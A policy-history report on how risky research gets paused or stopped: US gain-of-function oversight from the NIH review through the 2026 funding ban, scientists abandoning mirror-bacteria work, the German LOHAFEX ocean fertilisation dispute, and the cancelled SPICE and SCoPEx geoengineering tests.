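The review had consequences when it took place, but it is harder to say whether four referrals was too few. NIH officials told GAO that between late 2017 and mid-2024 the agency supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents and toxins listed in its separate policy on research open to misuse. Most of those were never candidates for the P3CO review, so these figures can't be used to calculate a referral rate.

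Earlier screening at the NIH's infectious disease institute may partly explain the low number. A staff committee there decides which proposals need the department's review. Applicants whose proposals are flagged can go ahead with the review, change or drop the part that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. A researcher who drops the risky part is not counted among the four. The low number could mean that staff flagged too few proposals, or that the prospect of review led people to redesign their experiments. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the department does not publish how many applicants took each option. Critics quoted by Zimmer and Mueller complained that the evaluations happened largely in secret.

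The other gap was research paid for without federal money. When a pathogen study at Boston University drew questions in 2022, university officials said that federal funds had not paid for it and the rules did not apply, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens with pandemic potential. As of December 2025, the government had not created one.

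### The 2024 policy

The biosecurity board began work on reforms in January 2020 but set them aside to concentrate on the pandemic. In January 2023, it proposed oversight of a wider range of viruses than earlier rules, which had concentrated on microbes that were both highly contagious and highly lethal. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) attribute this partly to COVID-19, which did enormous damage even though it kills only a tiny fraction of the people it infects.

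The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued the resulting policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reports that it merged three sets of rules into one and required special review for more experiments, though it was narrower than a 2023 draft. Research on extinct pathogens would face the closest scrutiny but could still go ahead. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised federal oversight as too weak, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would still not get details of risky projects.

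Like its predecessors, the policy covered only research that the US government paid for. Supporters writing in the New York Times called it the world's strongest set of rules for this kind of science and asked Congress to extend it to every funder, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. Congress had not done so by 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order that displaced the policy a day before it was due to take effect.

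### The order of May 2025

On 7 May the NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy and stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined by the seven outcomes. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), NIH promised a replacement policy within 120 days of the order, or by early September. On 18 June, in a second *Implementation Update* (2025), it ended support for dangerous gain-of-function projects by foreign entities in "countries of concern", or in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended all other such projects at least until the new policy was in force. It would not consider requests for exceptions.

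The order effectively ended the foreign projects but paused the American ones. The Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* blurred this distinction by reporting that the agency would terminate all such funding. Both measures also covered collaborations that involved no NIH money, so a partner could lose access to NIH staff and facilities even if it had never received a grant.

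By July the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), an advocacy organisation that works on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. The agency had flagged 12 of these under the outcome for resistance to treatment. According to the group, most of the suspended tuberculosis studies looked for the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Some aimed to weaken the bacterium. The researchers wanted to understand existing resistance, but a reviewer searching for the word "resistance" would find it in every proposal.

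The suspensions also reached antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The report also notes that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, which makes it an unlikely source of the sudden pandemic that worries supporters of the order. Treatment Action Group has an obvious interest in tuberculosis funding, but other groups objected too. In July, forty organisations led by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) signed a letter to the NIH's director. ASM (2025) described the suspended work as including research "long recognized as essential to public health".

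The NIH explained how it chose the projects in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. According to the statement, NIH leadership asked the infectious disease institute for every project that *could* fall under the definition. Staff drew up the list, then removed the projects they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, the NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group, citing the Washington Post, says that in the same episode Memoli overrode experts to suspend nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies they had judged safe.

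The two accounts agree on what happened but differ on whose job it was to judge. Pausing everything that might be covered and sorting it out afterwards is defensible if the sorting is quick, but the agency allowed no exceptions and the rules for sorting were more than a year away. Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension, in a letter to the White House that Science obtained.

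Internal review can fail in opposite directions. The complaint about the 2016 committee is that NIH scientists were too lenient with research their agency wanted to fund. With the 2025 list, NIH scientists tried to narrow a stop and a superior overruled them. An independent reviewer would offer some protection against both problems, provided that neither supporters nor opponents of the project could overrule the decision.

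### The replacement policy of July 2026

The promised policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It replaces the 2024 policy and the older rules that policy had absorbed. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which the 2024 policy would have subjected to review. The ban includes recreating extinct pathogens and making mirror organisms.

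In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. It is the first prohibition to use that term, but NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976 already barred grantees from making plant diseases more virulent, which would be classed as dangerous gain-of-function research today. NIH is now replacing those guidelines too. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), which closed in October, proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biological hazards.

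Below the ban is a second category, "potential" dangerous research, for experiments that might produce one of the seven outcomes. An agency can fund these only after an outside review. A proposal to study how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a drug would probably go through these stages:

1. Before applying, the lead researcher decides whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous under the policy, and confirms the decision in writing.
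2. If it may be either, the researcher and a review panel at the university, with at least five expert members, carry out a first analysis of risks and benefits.
3. If the agency is considering the proposal, they add a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiment so that it cannot become dangerous gain-of-function research.
4. A single federal review body examines the proposal and makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable.
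5. The agency decides. If it pays for the work, the university's panel checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

If the review body never makes a recommendation, the project gets no money, so the work stops by default. Once research is under way, the policy requires a lead researcher who finds that an experiment may meet the definition of dangerous research to halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Few of the other rules in this history are as specific about who must stop which work, and how soon.

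The researchers who declare whether their work is covered also have the most to lose by stopping it. To counter this, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that work is not covered. A researcher or university that fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose all federal life-science funding for up to five years, so scientists who are unsure have good reason to report. If many do, harmless projects will fill the review body's queue, as they filled the suspension list in 2025.

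### Is the new definition any clearer?

Under the policy, research "has the potential" to cause an outcome if relevant experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely are excluded, which should help a researcher whose experiment could go wrong only through a string of accidents.

Other parts of the text conflict. A footnote to the ban states that benefits to medicine should be weighed against harm to society, but the table it belongs to lists the research as "prohibited". It is unclear whether a valuable experiment can be exempt from the ban or whether the weighing applies only to borderline cases. Potentially dangerous research is permitted after review, but the definition of a risk mitigation plan specifies that it is not a plan for allowing such research. The most likely reading is that reviewers may approve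 a project only once its design has changed enough to take it out of that category, but the agencies could interpret the text differently.

Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter controls for years, thought the policy could be carried out in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). He had cautiously supported the 2025 order, as Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported at the time. Others objected to the ban itself. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. The policy exempts the development of essential medical products, but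 much of what GAO's experts valued was basic knowledge that might lead to a product later.

The new review body partly addresses the old complaint that reviewers worked inside the funding agency. It is a single body for the whole government, its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report on its recommendations. But the funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and its recommendations do not bind the agency that asked for them. Agency heads can also request a faster review, finished within 30 days, for work that responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. They may do so only if the benefits exceed the risks, which is what the reviewers are supposed to determine.

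### What restarts the suspended work

The projects that the NIH suspended in 2025 did not restart when the policy appeared. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, the general suspension ends once the agencies publish their guidance and the government establishes the review body. Each flagged project can then go through the new process. In September 2026 the projects, about 40 in all, were still on hold.

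The policy gave the agencies until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The suspension does not end automatically on either date. If an agency is late, its researchers keep waiting, and the policy gives them no way to force a decision. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to create their own review panels, and no potentially dangerous proposal can go forward without one. A tuberculosis laboratory that lost its funding in the summer of 2025 could therefore wait more than a year and a half before anyone assessed its project. By then its staff may have found other jobs, which would end the project.

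This is the reverse of 2012, when the scientists chose the length of the pause and could end it themselves. Neither arrangement is satisfactory, because the scientists who decided when it was safe to resume in 2012 wanted to resume, and the people who have made that decision since 2025 have lost little by waiting.

### Private money and foreign partners

The ban still does not cover research without federal funding. The policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would take a new law. In the meantime, it uses federal money as leverage. A university that receives federal funding for life sciences must check for any such research paid for from other sources and report it every year. In a case like Boston University's, the university would have to disclose the experiment but not necessarily cancel it. The policy only encourages organisations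 without federal funding to adopt similar oversight, and warns that refusing could affect their chances of getting federal money later, which puts little pressure on a private company that does not want that money.

Purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, is also exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make such an agent. OSTP is to assemble a group to monitor work that combines biology with artificial intelligence.

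Foreign partners face much wider restrictions. The policy bars federal money for any life-science research, dangerous or not, carried out in a country of concern, or elsewhere outside the United States by a person or institution on the government's list. Treatment Action Group gives China as an example of the countries affected by the 2025 order, and under the new policy even a harmless study of crops there would be ineligible. In other countries, the funding agency must determine that the partner's laboratory meets American standards before it pays.

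One member of a consortium can therefore attach its own safety rules to its share of the budget and impose them on everyone who depends on that share. It can also remove a partner for reasons unrelated to the hazard. Concern about American-funded coronavirus research in Wuhan was one reason for the 2024 rules, as Science reported. Cutting off funds ends American responsibility for such work, but if other funders replace the money, the research continues without the American reviewers, and the United States loses most of its influence over how safely it is done.

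In October 2026 the NIH applied a narrower restriction, reviving a network for studying emerging diseases but banning it from hunting for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers told reporters that the ban conflicted with the network's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Virus hunting raises a different problem from gain-of-function research because a wild virus can be dangerous without being altered. The ban stops the work before an unknown virus reaches a laboratory, but it applies only to the network, so another government could still fund the same surveys.

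## Mirror life: researchers who gave up a project before it was possible

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that nobody should create mirror bacteria, which some of them had once hoped to build. They were trying to stop the research at least ten years before anyone could finish it. The bird flu pause of 2012, by contrast, began after two laboratories had made the viruses that caused the alarm.

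Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, a property called chirality. Life uses right-handed building blocks for DNA and RNA, and left-handed ones for proteins. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. On its own it would function as well as its ordinary counterpart, but its molecules would not fit those of other organisms. "My left glove won't fit my right hand," Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, said in Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

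Evolution works in small steps, so it cannot produce a mirror organism, which would require reversing all of a cell's molecules at once. The hazard will therefore exist only if somebody creates it.

### Why isolation came to look dangerous

The mismatch between mirror life and natural life at first looked like a safety feature. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, Ed Regis and George Church proposed mirror life in their book *Regenesis* as a sandbox for experiments that would not affect the rest of nature. Church later co-wrote *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), which argued that the same mismatch could make mirror bacteria very hard to stop.

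One of the co-authors, the immunologist Timothy Hand, was not worried at first because mammals can make antibodies against any shape (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). But before the body makes antibodies, other immune cells must detect the invader, using receptors that are themselves chiral. The body must also cut up the invader's proteins to trigger the next stage, and in experiments mirror proteins resisted cutting. An infected animal might therefore never mount a proper defence.

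Outside the body, mirror bacteria would resist the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria, and perhaps resist many predators too. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans", though they called their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

The Asilomar conference matched containment to risk when hazards were uncertain. Adamala and colleagues rejected that approach for mirror bacteria because even high-security laboratories have accidents, and because once somebody had built a deliberately weakened strain, others could fairly easily remove its weaknesses. Medicines and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could deploy them throughout the natural world. According to the technical report published with the paper, countermeasures released into the wild had "little realistic prospect"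 of averting the harm (quoted by Hanks in The Debrief).

### How the researchers changed their minds

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in northern Virginia to suggest ambitious projects to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes that everybody "thought this was cool". The NSF then awarded a grant for designing and building mirror cells, and Adamala was one of the recipients. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) puts the grant at $4 million, and Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts it at $3 million. China's national science foundation also supported work on mirror biology, and the European Commission funded a research consortium, MirrorBio, with goals similar to the NSF project's.

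Warnings already existed. In 1992, after chemists made the first mirror protein, a letter in Science pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, reminded a workshop that Wired had raised a similar worry in 2010. Synthetic biologists did not take these warnings seriously because mirror organisms seemed so remote. The chemists making larger mirror molecules and the biologists building synthetic cells had also not noticed how far each other's work had advanced. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting.

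The reassessment began with Kevin Esvelt, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who was funded to study biological dangers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, began supporting his biosecurity work, including work on mirror life, in 2019. Over dinner in February 2022, Esvelt described the problem to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in the reasoning. Relman found none, and the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he then asked offered no reassurance either. By late 2023 a larger group, including Adamala and the chemist Jack Szostak, was inviting experts to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Glass became convinced in early 2024, and described feeling ill at the thought that much of the past 20 years' work might have prepared the way for a catastrophe.

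The group tested arguments and did not run experiments on organisms. Experts who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign its conclusions, so the 38 signatures do not measure opinion in the field. The number of signatories matters less than the fact that most began as sceptics and some were arguing against their own projects.

Before publication, members of the group briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the NIH, the NSF, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and Brazilian funders. They reached the Chinese government only "indirectly", according to Glass, although China was one of the main funders of mirror biology.

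### What the 2024 paper recommended

Adamala and colleagues treated different kinds of work differently:

| Work | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Research that aims to create a mirror organism, even a contained one | Forbid it, and have funders refuse it |
| Making a complete mirror genome, or a full set of mirror proteins | Take steps to prevent it |
| Buying certain mirror-image building blocks | Consider monitoring sales |
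| Mirror molecules for medicines and laboratory tools | No new restrictions |
| Most research on synthetic cells of ordinary chirality | Continue |
| Studies of immune responses, detection and countermeasures | Consider open, international programmes that make no mirror bacteria or key precursors |

The first recommendation would lapse only if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to create it. But much of the evidence may be impossible to get without creating the organism. Many of the risks would remain poorly understood "unless it comes into being", according to the record of a January 2025 meeting convened by the UK Government Office for Science, as reported in *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, a 2026 paper on detection.

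Researchers can still learn a lot from single molecules. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told Ireland that the next big thing to check was whether the immune system would really fail to detect mirror bacteria, and that this "shouldn't be hard". A reassuring result would weaken one part of the case against mirror life, but it could not show how a living organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. The condition for restarting the work probably cannot be fully met at present, so the recommendation is closer to abandonment than to a pause.

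### Meetings, refusals and a federal ban

Some of the scientists set up a nonprofit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to continue the discussion. In 2025 specialists met at a Carnegie Endowment workshop in May, in Paris in June and in Manchester in September. The fund asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which also took place in September. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes a symposium in Tokyo where researchers who build synthetic cells watched a video message from James Smith, who leads the fund. Because one organisation was involved in several of these events, their number is weak evidence of independent concern.

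Endorsements from established bodies are more telling. Germany's Central Commission for Biological Safety backed the paper's recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. An entreaty from the 2025 Asilomar meeting opposed creating mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe, nearly the same condition as the paper's. In a joint statement quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, Chinese and American policy organisations agreed that "such organisms should never be created".

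None of these statements binds a laboratory. Refusals by funders have more practical effect, and so far they have come mainly from the United States. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation announced that it would not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism, Ornes reports, and Renaissance Philanthropy published a similar refusal in November 2025. In October 2025 UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". Ireland reports that the earlier American, Chinese and European projects have shrunk or ended, but neither Ireland nor Ornes mentions a public refusal by the Chinese or European funders. An applicant turned away by one funder can try another, so NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders jointly restrict money for high-risk mirror biology through an existing agreement,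 the Bio Funders Compact.

The firmest rule is the U.S. government's funding ban of July 2026, which covers the "creation of mirror organisms" in a footnote. The NSF, which funded work towards mirror cells in 2019, can no longer do so. The footnote does not mention the precursors that Adamala and colleagues wanted to prevent, and the ban does not cover private funding. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against creating mirror life by September 2026.

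Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium, which seemed "a simple ask", on work that leads directly to mirror life. A moratorium should be easy to agree on, since Ireland reports that the paper's co-authors know of nobody trying to create mirror bacteria. Agreeing on the earlier stages of the research is much harder.

### Where useful chemistry ends

Dozens of groups, some at pharmaceutical companies, have studied mirror-image proteins, DNA and RNA over the past three decades, according to Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. The body's enzymes break such molecules down slowly, so a mirror drug could last longer and provoke less of an immune response. The same mismatch between mirror molecules and the body's enzymes and immune system makes a living mirror cell alarming.

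The sharpest disagreement concerns the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror drugs more efficiently than chemical synthesis does. Adamala would stop short of building one, because the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu replies that a molecular tool is still far from a living cell, and wants guidelines that cover all unnatural molecules, not only mirror ones. As a compromise, Fady suggests letting researchers use mirror ribosomes outside cells, provided that nobody ever puts one into an organism or a synthetic cell. This would preserve the medical benefit, but once the ribosome existed, the remaining barrier would be researchers' promise not to put it into a cell or organism. The 2024 paper does not list the ribosome among the precursors, so Adamala's limit is stricter than the text that all 38 authors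 signed.

People who make mirror drugs fear that restrictions will spread. According to Wikipedia, Sven Klussmann of Aptarion Biotech warned against restricting research "too early", and David Van Valen, founder of Aizen Therapeutics, called most of the concerns "overblown". Both have a commercial interest, but the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall also thinks research and funding bans are premature. Adamala and colleagues proposed no new restrictions on mirror drugs, which addresses the worry about present products but leaves it unclear whether future manufacturing methods would be restricted.

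Other critics question the danger itself. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported an objection that the warning said too little about the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs available. Some scientists point out that certain sugars already occur in both mirror forms, and that the immune system recognises both. The sugar argument is a good reason to run the experiments Fady wants. The drug argument is weaker, because computer simulations by Fady and a colleague suggest that few antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, and no drug could protect wild plants and animals across whole ecosystems.

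*Mirror Life*, an essay against outright bans, cites the view that scientists have repeatedly called for moratoria over disasters that never happened, including those feared from recombinant DNA. But researchers could tighten or relax the Asilomar rules as results came in, whereas nobody could recall a mirror bacterium once it had spread through the environment.

Esvelt argues that a small fraction of the economy is never worth risking humanity's entire future. That argument alone would justify banning almost anything that someone could connect to extinction. The case against mirror bacteria is stronger because their benefits appear small. Chemists can make mirror drugs without them, and other methods are available for the cell therapies they might one day make possible.

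### Why giving it up cost so little

Nobody was selling a product that depended on mirror bacteria, and no member state had paid for a building to make them in. Researchers estimate that creating a mirror bacterium would take 10 to 30 years and cost about $500 million, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. Even at $4 million, the NSF grant was less than 1 per cent of that. The few groups involved could also continue most of their work, because the paper proposed few restrictions on research into synthetic cells and mirror molecules. They gave up a distant goal, whereas the tuberculosis researchers whom the NIH suspended in 2025 lost funding for projects already under way.

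Because the researchers stopped early, they also have no mirror bacterium to guard against thieves or dissenting members who might take it home. A joint research project could gain some of the same advantages by placing its first hold point before it signs construction contracts or promises its members a share in a product.

Projects are easiest to stop early, when there is the least evidence that they are dangerous. Abandoning mirror life in 1992 would have meant giving up even less, but that year's warning rested on little more than a theoretical argument, and no funder acted on it. By 2024 the technology had advanced far enough for specialists to examine the danger in detail, and researchers still had little to give up. Other projects may not have a period when the danger can be examined this closely and stopping is still easy.

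The period before mirror organisms can be created will not last, even if everyone respects the ban on creating them. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board noted that progress on mirror molecules could make a mirror microbe cheaper to create. BBC Science Focus reports that the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund warned at the end of 2025 that other kinds of biological research might inadvertently make mirror organisms possible. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, said many of the people consulted thought it was too early to act. Zakaria asked what signs would show that it was no longer too early, and who would be responsible for watching for them.

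## Ocean fertilisation and stratospheric tests: projects halted by their funders

On 7 January 2009 the German icebreaker *Polarstern* left Cape Town to carry out LOHAFEX, an ocean fertilisation experiment that German and Indian researchers had been planning since 2005. Less than a week later, the German research ministry suspended it. Unlike the scientists who gave up mirror life, the ministry was stopping a project that already had a ship at sea and a foreign partner waiting for it to proceed.

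The researchers wanted to spread iron sulphate over 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean, where a shortage of iron limits the growth of phytoplankton, the drifting algae at the base of the food web. Added iron makes the algae bloom, and they take up carbon dioxide as they grow. Carbon in material that sinks into the deep ocean stays there for a long time, but animals and bacteria turn it back into carbon dioxide if they consume the material near the surface. Some people hoped to slow global warming this way and to sell carbon credits for doing it.

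### Two treaties, two answers

In May 2008 Germany had chaired a meeting in Bonn where members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on ocean fertilisation. The decision asked governments to prevent such activities until there was an adequate scientific basis for them and a global system to control them. The only exception was for small-scale research "within coastal waters", whereas LOHAFEX would take place in the open ocean. Exempt research also required a prior assessment of its effects and strict control, and could not be used to sell carbon credits.

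That October, members of the London Convention and London Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, adopted a looser rule. It allowed legitimate scientific research if governments assessed each project with the utmost caution.

The Alfred Wegener Institute, the German polar research centre that ran the ship, argued that "coastal waters" was legally unclear and made no scientific sense as a limit. Lawyers also doubted that the biodiversity decision was binding. In *Ocean iron fertilization*, Güssow, Proelss and colleagues (2010) concluded that it was not binding and that the dumping treaties allowed legitimate experiments. But they conceded that small coastal studies are unsuitable for this research, so the decision was in effect a moratorium that included scientific experiments. This concession is more credible because Proelss had written a legal opinion on LOHAFEX and he and his colleagues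 argue for more research.

The environment ministry therefore had the better reading of the text, but it could not enforce that reading through the convention because the convention provides no direct sanctions, as the government told members of parliament in *Das LOHAFEX-Experiment im südlichen Polarmeer* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2009).

### Two weeks of review with the ship at sea

ETC Group (2009), a campaign organisation, accused the researchers of clearly breaching the moratorium. The environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, wrote to the research minister, Annette Schavan, asking her to stop the experiment immediately. According to TerraDaily, Schavan's ministry replied that it thought the environment ministry had already agreed to the institute's experiment. The institute's director, Karin Lochte, said the environment ministry had raised no objections when it first heard of the plans (Geoengineering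 Monitor, *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended*, 2009).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2008 | The environment ministry learns of LOHAFEX through an enquiry from the foreign office |
| 7 January 2009 | *Polarstern* leaves Cape Town |
| 12 or 13 January | The research ministry suspends the experiment |
| 16 January | The institute submits a risk assessment based on the London treaties' guidance |
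| 23 January | The environment ministry receives four outside reviews |
| 25 January | The federal nature conservation agency sends its opinion |
| 26 January | Three ministries meet, and the research ministry approves the experiment |
| 27 January | The ship begins spreading iron |

The institute had analysed the environmental effects for its own scientific advisers before the voyage, but it did not submit the assessment for outside review until nine days after the ship sailed. The research ministry consulted the other two ministries and ordered the reviews to give the government a broader basis for judging the risks, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Polarstern-Expedition und Algendüngung* (2009).

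The British Antarctic Survey and IFM-GEOMAR, a marine research institute in Kiel, reviewed the ecology. The Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg and the Walther Schücking Institute in Kiel reviewed the law. A French marine institute declined to take part because it lacked the capacity and had no experience with large iron experiments. The reviewers had at most a week to read the new risk assessment, but could also draw on about a dozen earlier iron experiments. They expected no lasting effect on the ecosystem.

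The nature conservation agency, which reports to the environment ministry, found gaps in the assessment. It thought the bloom could have harmful effects, depending on how it developed, but that these would very probably be short-lived. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, said in a statement published by Scoop that the British and German assessments fell far short of what was required in both substance and procedure.

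Schavan saw no remaining scientific or legal objection, according to Yahoo News (2009). Gabriel's Federal Environment Ministry still objected, complaining in *Federal Environment Ministry regrets approval by Federal Research Ministry* (2009) that the site was not in coastal waters, that nobody had guaranteed independent monitoring and that gaps in the risk assessment remained. The two ministries took no vote and had no agreed arbiter, so the Research Ministry decided because it funded the research. A month later, the government's answers to parliament still recorded "differing views" on whether LOHAFEX complied with the biodiversity decision.

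India was paying half the costs, and when its science ministry and its embassy in Berlin heard of the German doubts, they pressed Germany to keep its commitments. The German government later acknowledged that cancelling would have hurt cooperation with India and could have damaged Germany's reputation as a reliable partner. Both concerns would have been just as strong if the reviewers had found a serious risk. An assessment before the two sides signed the contract in December 2008 would have faced less of this pressure.

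### What the pause cost, and what the experiment found

The suspension delayed the fertilisation by only a few days. The researchers needed a stable eddy, a rotating body of water that would hold the iron in one place, and they spent the pause surveying candidates. *The Expedition of the Research Vessel "Polarstern" to the Antarctic in 2009* (Smetacek and Naqvi, 2010) reports that the researchers also examined melting icebergs as a "Plan B" in case permission never came, but found them unsuitable. The most suitable eddy was the first they had surveyed, on 16 January. They returned to it on 25 January, one day before the approval.

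The ship spread ten tonnes of iron sulphate, half the planned amount, because the layer of water to be fertilised was shallower than expected. A second dose followed 18 days later. The algae doubled their biomass within two weeks, but small crustaceans ate much of the growth and little extra carbon sank. The scientists observed no toxic algae and no harmful change in trace gases.

The Lohafex scientists concluded that fertilising the northern half of the Southern Ocean would not remove much carbon dioxide from the air, according to the Alfred Wegener Institute's *Lohafex provides new insights on plankton ecology* (2009). This gave opponents of commercial fertilisation some of their best evidence. The German government, which opposed commercial use, had argued for allowing small experiments because they could supply scientific grounds for outlawing the practice.

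In 2013 members of the London Protocol adopted amendments to regulate marine geoengineering, including ocean fertilisation (IMO, *Marine geoengineering including ocean fertilization to be regulated*, 2013). Scientific demand for trials has since grown. In *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials*, Buesseler, Bianchi and Yoon (2026) call for trials covering about 1,000 square kilometres and lasting more than three to six months, because earlier ones were too small and short to show whether the method works. Such a trial would cover more than three times the area of LOHAFEX, so it would be even harder to describe as small-scale.

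### SPICE and its stage gate

LOHAFEX had no hold point at which its critics could be heard before the ship sailed. British research councils built one into SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), which studied whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. For its outdoor test, the team planned to pump water through a hose to a tethered balloon about one kilometre up. This would have tested the engineering of the hose and balloon without putting any particles into the stratosphere.

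An independent panel judged the team's plans and advised the research councils whether the test should proceed and on what conditions, according to Disruptor League's *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (2013). The councils kept the decision, whereas a hold point set by a regulator, such as those at ITER, binds the funder too. The gate had five criteria:

| What the team had to show | Panel's verdict, June 2011 |
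|---|---|
| The test was safe, with its main risks identified and managed | Met |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team would explain the project's nature and purpose clearly | More work needed |
| The team had described future uses and their effects, and would keep reviewing them | More work needed |
| The team had ways to find out what the public and other interested groups thought | More work needed |

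In September 2011, the councils postponed the test on the panel's advice. It never took place, even though a public engagement study found that almost all participants would allow it. Very few were comfortable with using the particles themselves (Pidgeon, 2013).

While preparing a presentation, the team discovered that one of its co-investigators had filed a patent, according to Fondazione Bassetti (2013). Someone helping to judge the technology might therefore also profit from it. In May 2012 the researchers cancelled the test, citing both this concern and the lack of clear rules for such outdoor experiments. SPICE's laboratory work and computer modelling continued.

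The gate caused the postponement, and the project's own researchers chose to cancel. Fondazione Bassetti stresses that nobody ordered them to, but it is summarising a paper by researchers who worked alongside the project, took part in its decisions and had a stake in showing that the gate had encouraged scientists to reconsider.

The two decisions are still connected, because without the postponement the team would probably have flown the balloon in the autumn of 2011, before the patent became an issue. Nobody can know whether the panel would have approved the test on a second review. The gate's five criteria also had an obvious gap, since none required the researchers to declare their financial interests.

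### SCoPEx: a launch site says no

Harvard University's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) was designed to release a small plume of particles in the stratosphere and measure how it behaved. Its first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing particles.

The Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, objected. It found it remarkable that Harvard's advisory committee had no member from Sweden, according to Swedes in the States. On 31 March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the launch site, cancelled the flight, citing the division among scientists over geoengineering (AFP, *Controversial test flight aimed at cooling the planet cancelled*, 2021). The company could decline the job without a court order or a regulator's ruling.

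Harvard's committee also recommended suspending test flights until it could base a final recommendation on "robust and inclusive public engagement in Sweden", and it expected this to delay them until 2022 (Fountain and Flavelle, 2021). A committee member recalled in Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* that the researchers and the committee struggled over who should lead that engagement. A condition for restarting research is hard to meet when nobody is clearly responsible for meeting it.

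In late 2023 the researchers told the SCoPEx Advisory Committee that they intended to suspend the project (SCoPEx Advisory Committee, 2024). Harvard announced in March 2024 that the lead researcher, Frank Keutsch, was no longer pursuing it. Harvey (2024) attributes the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents.

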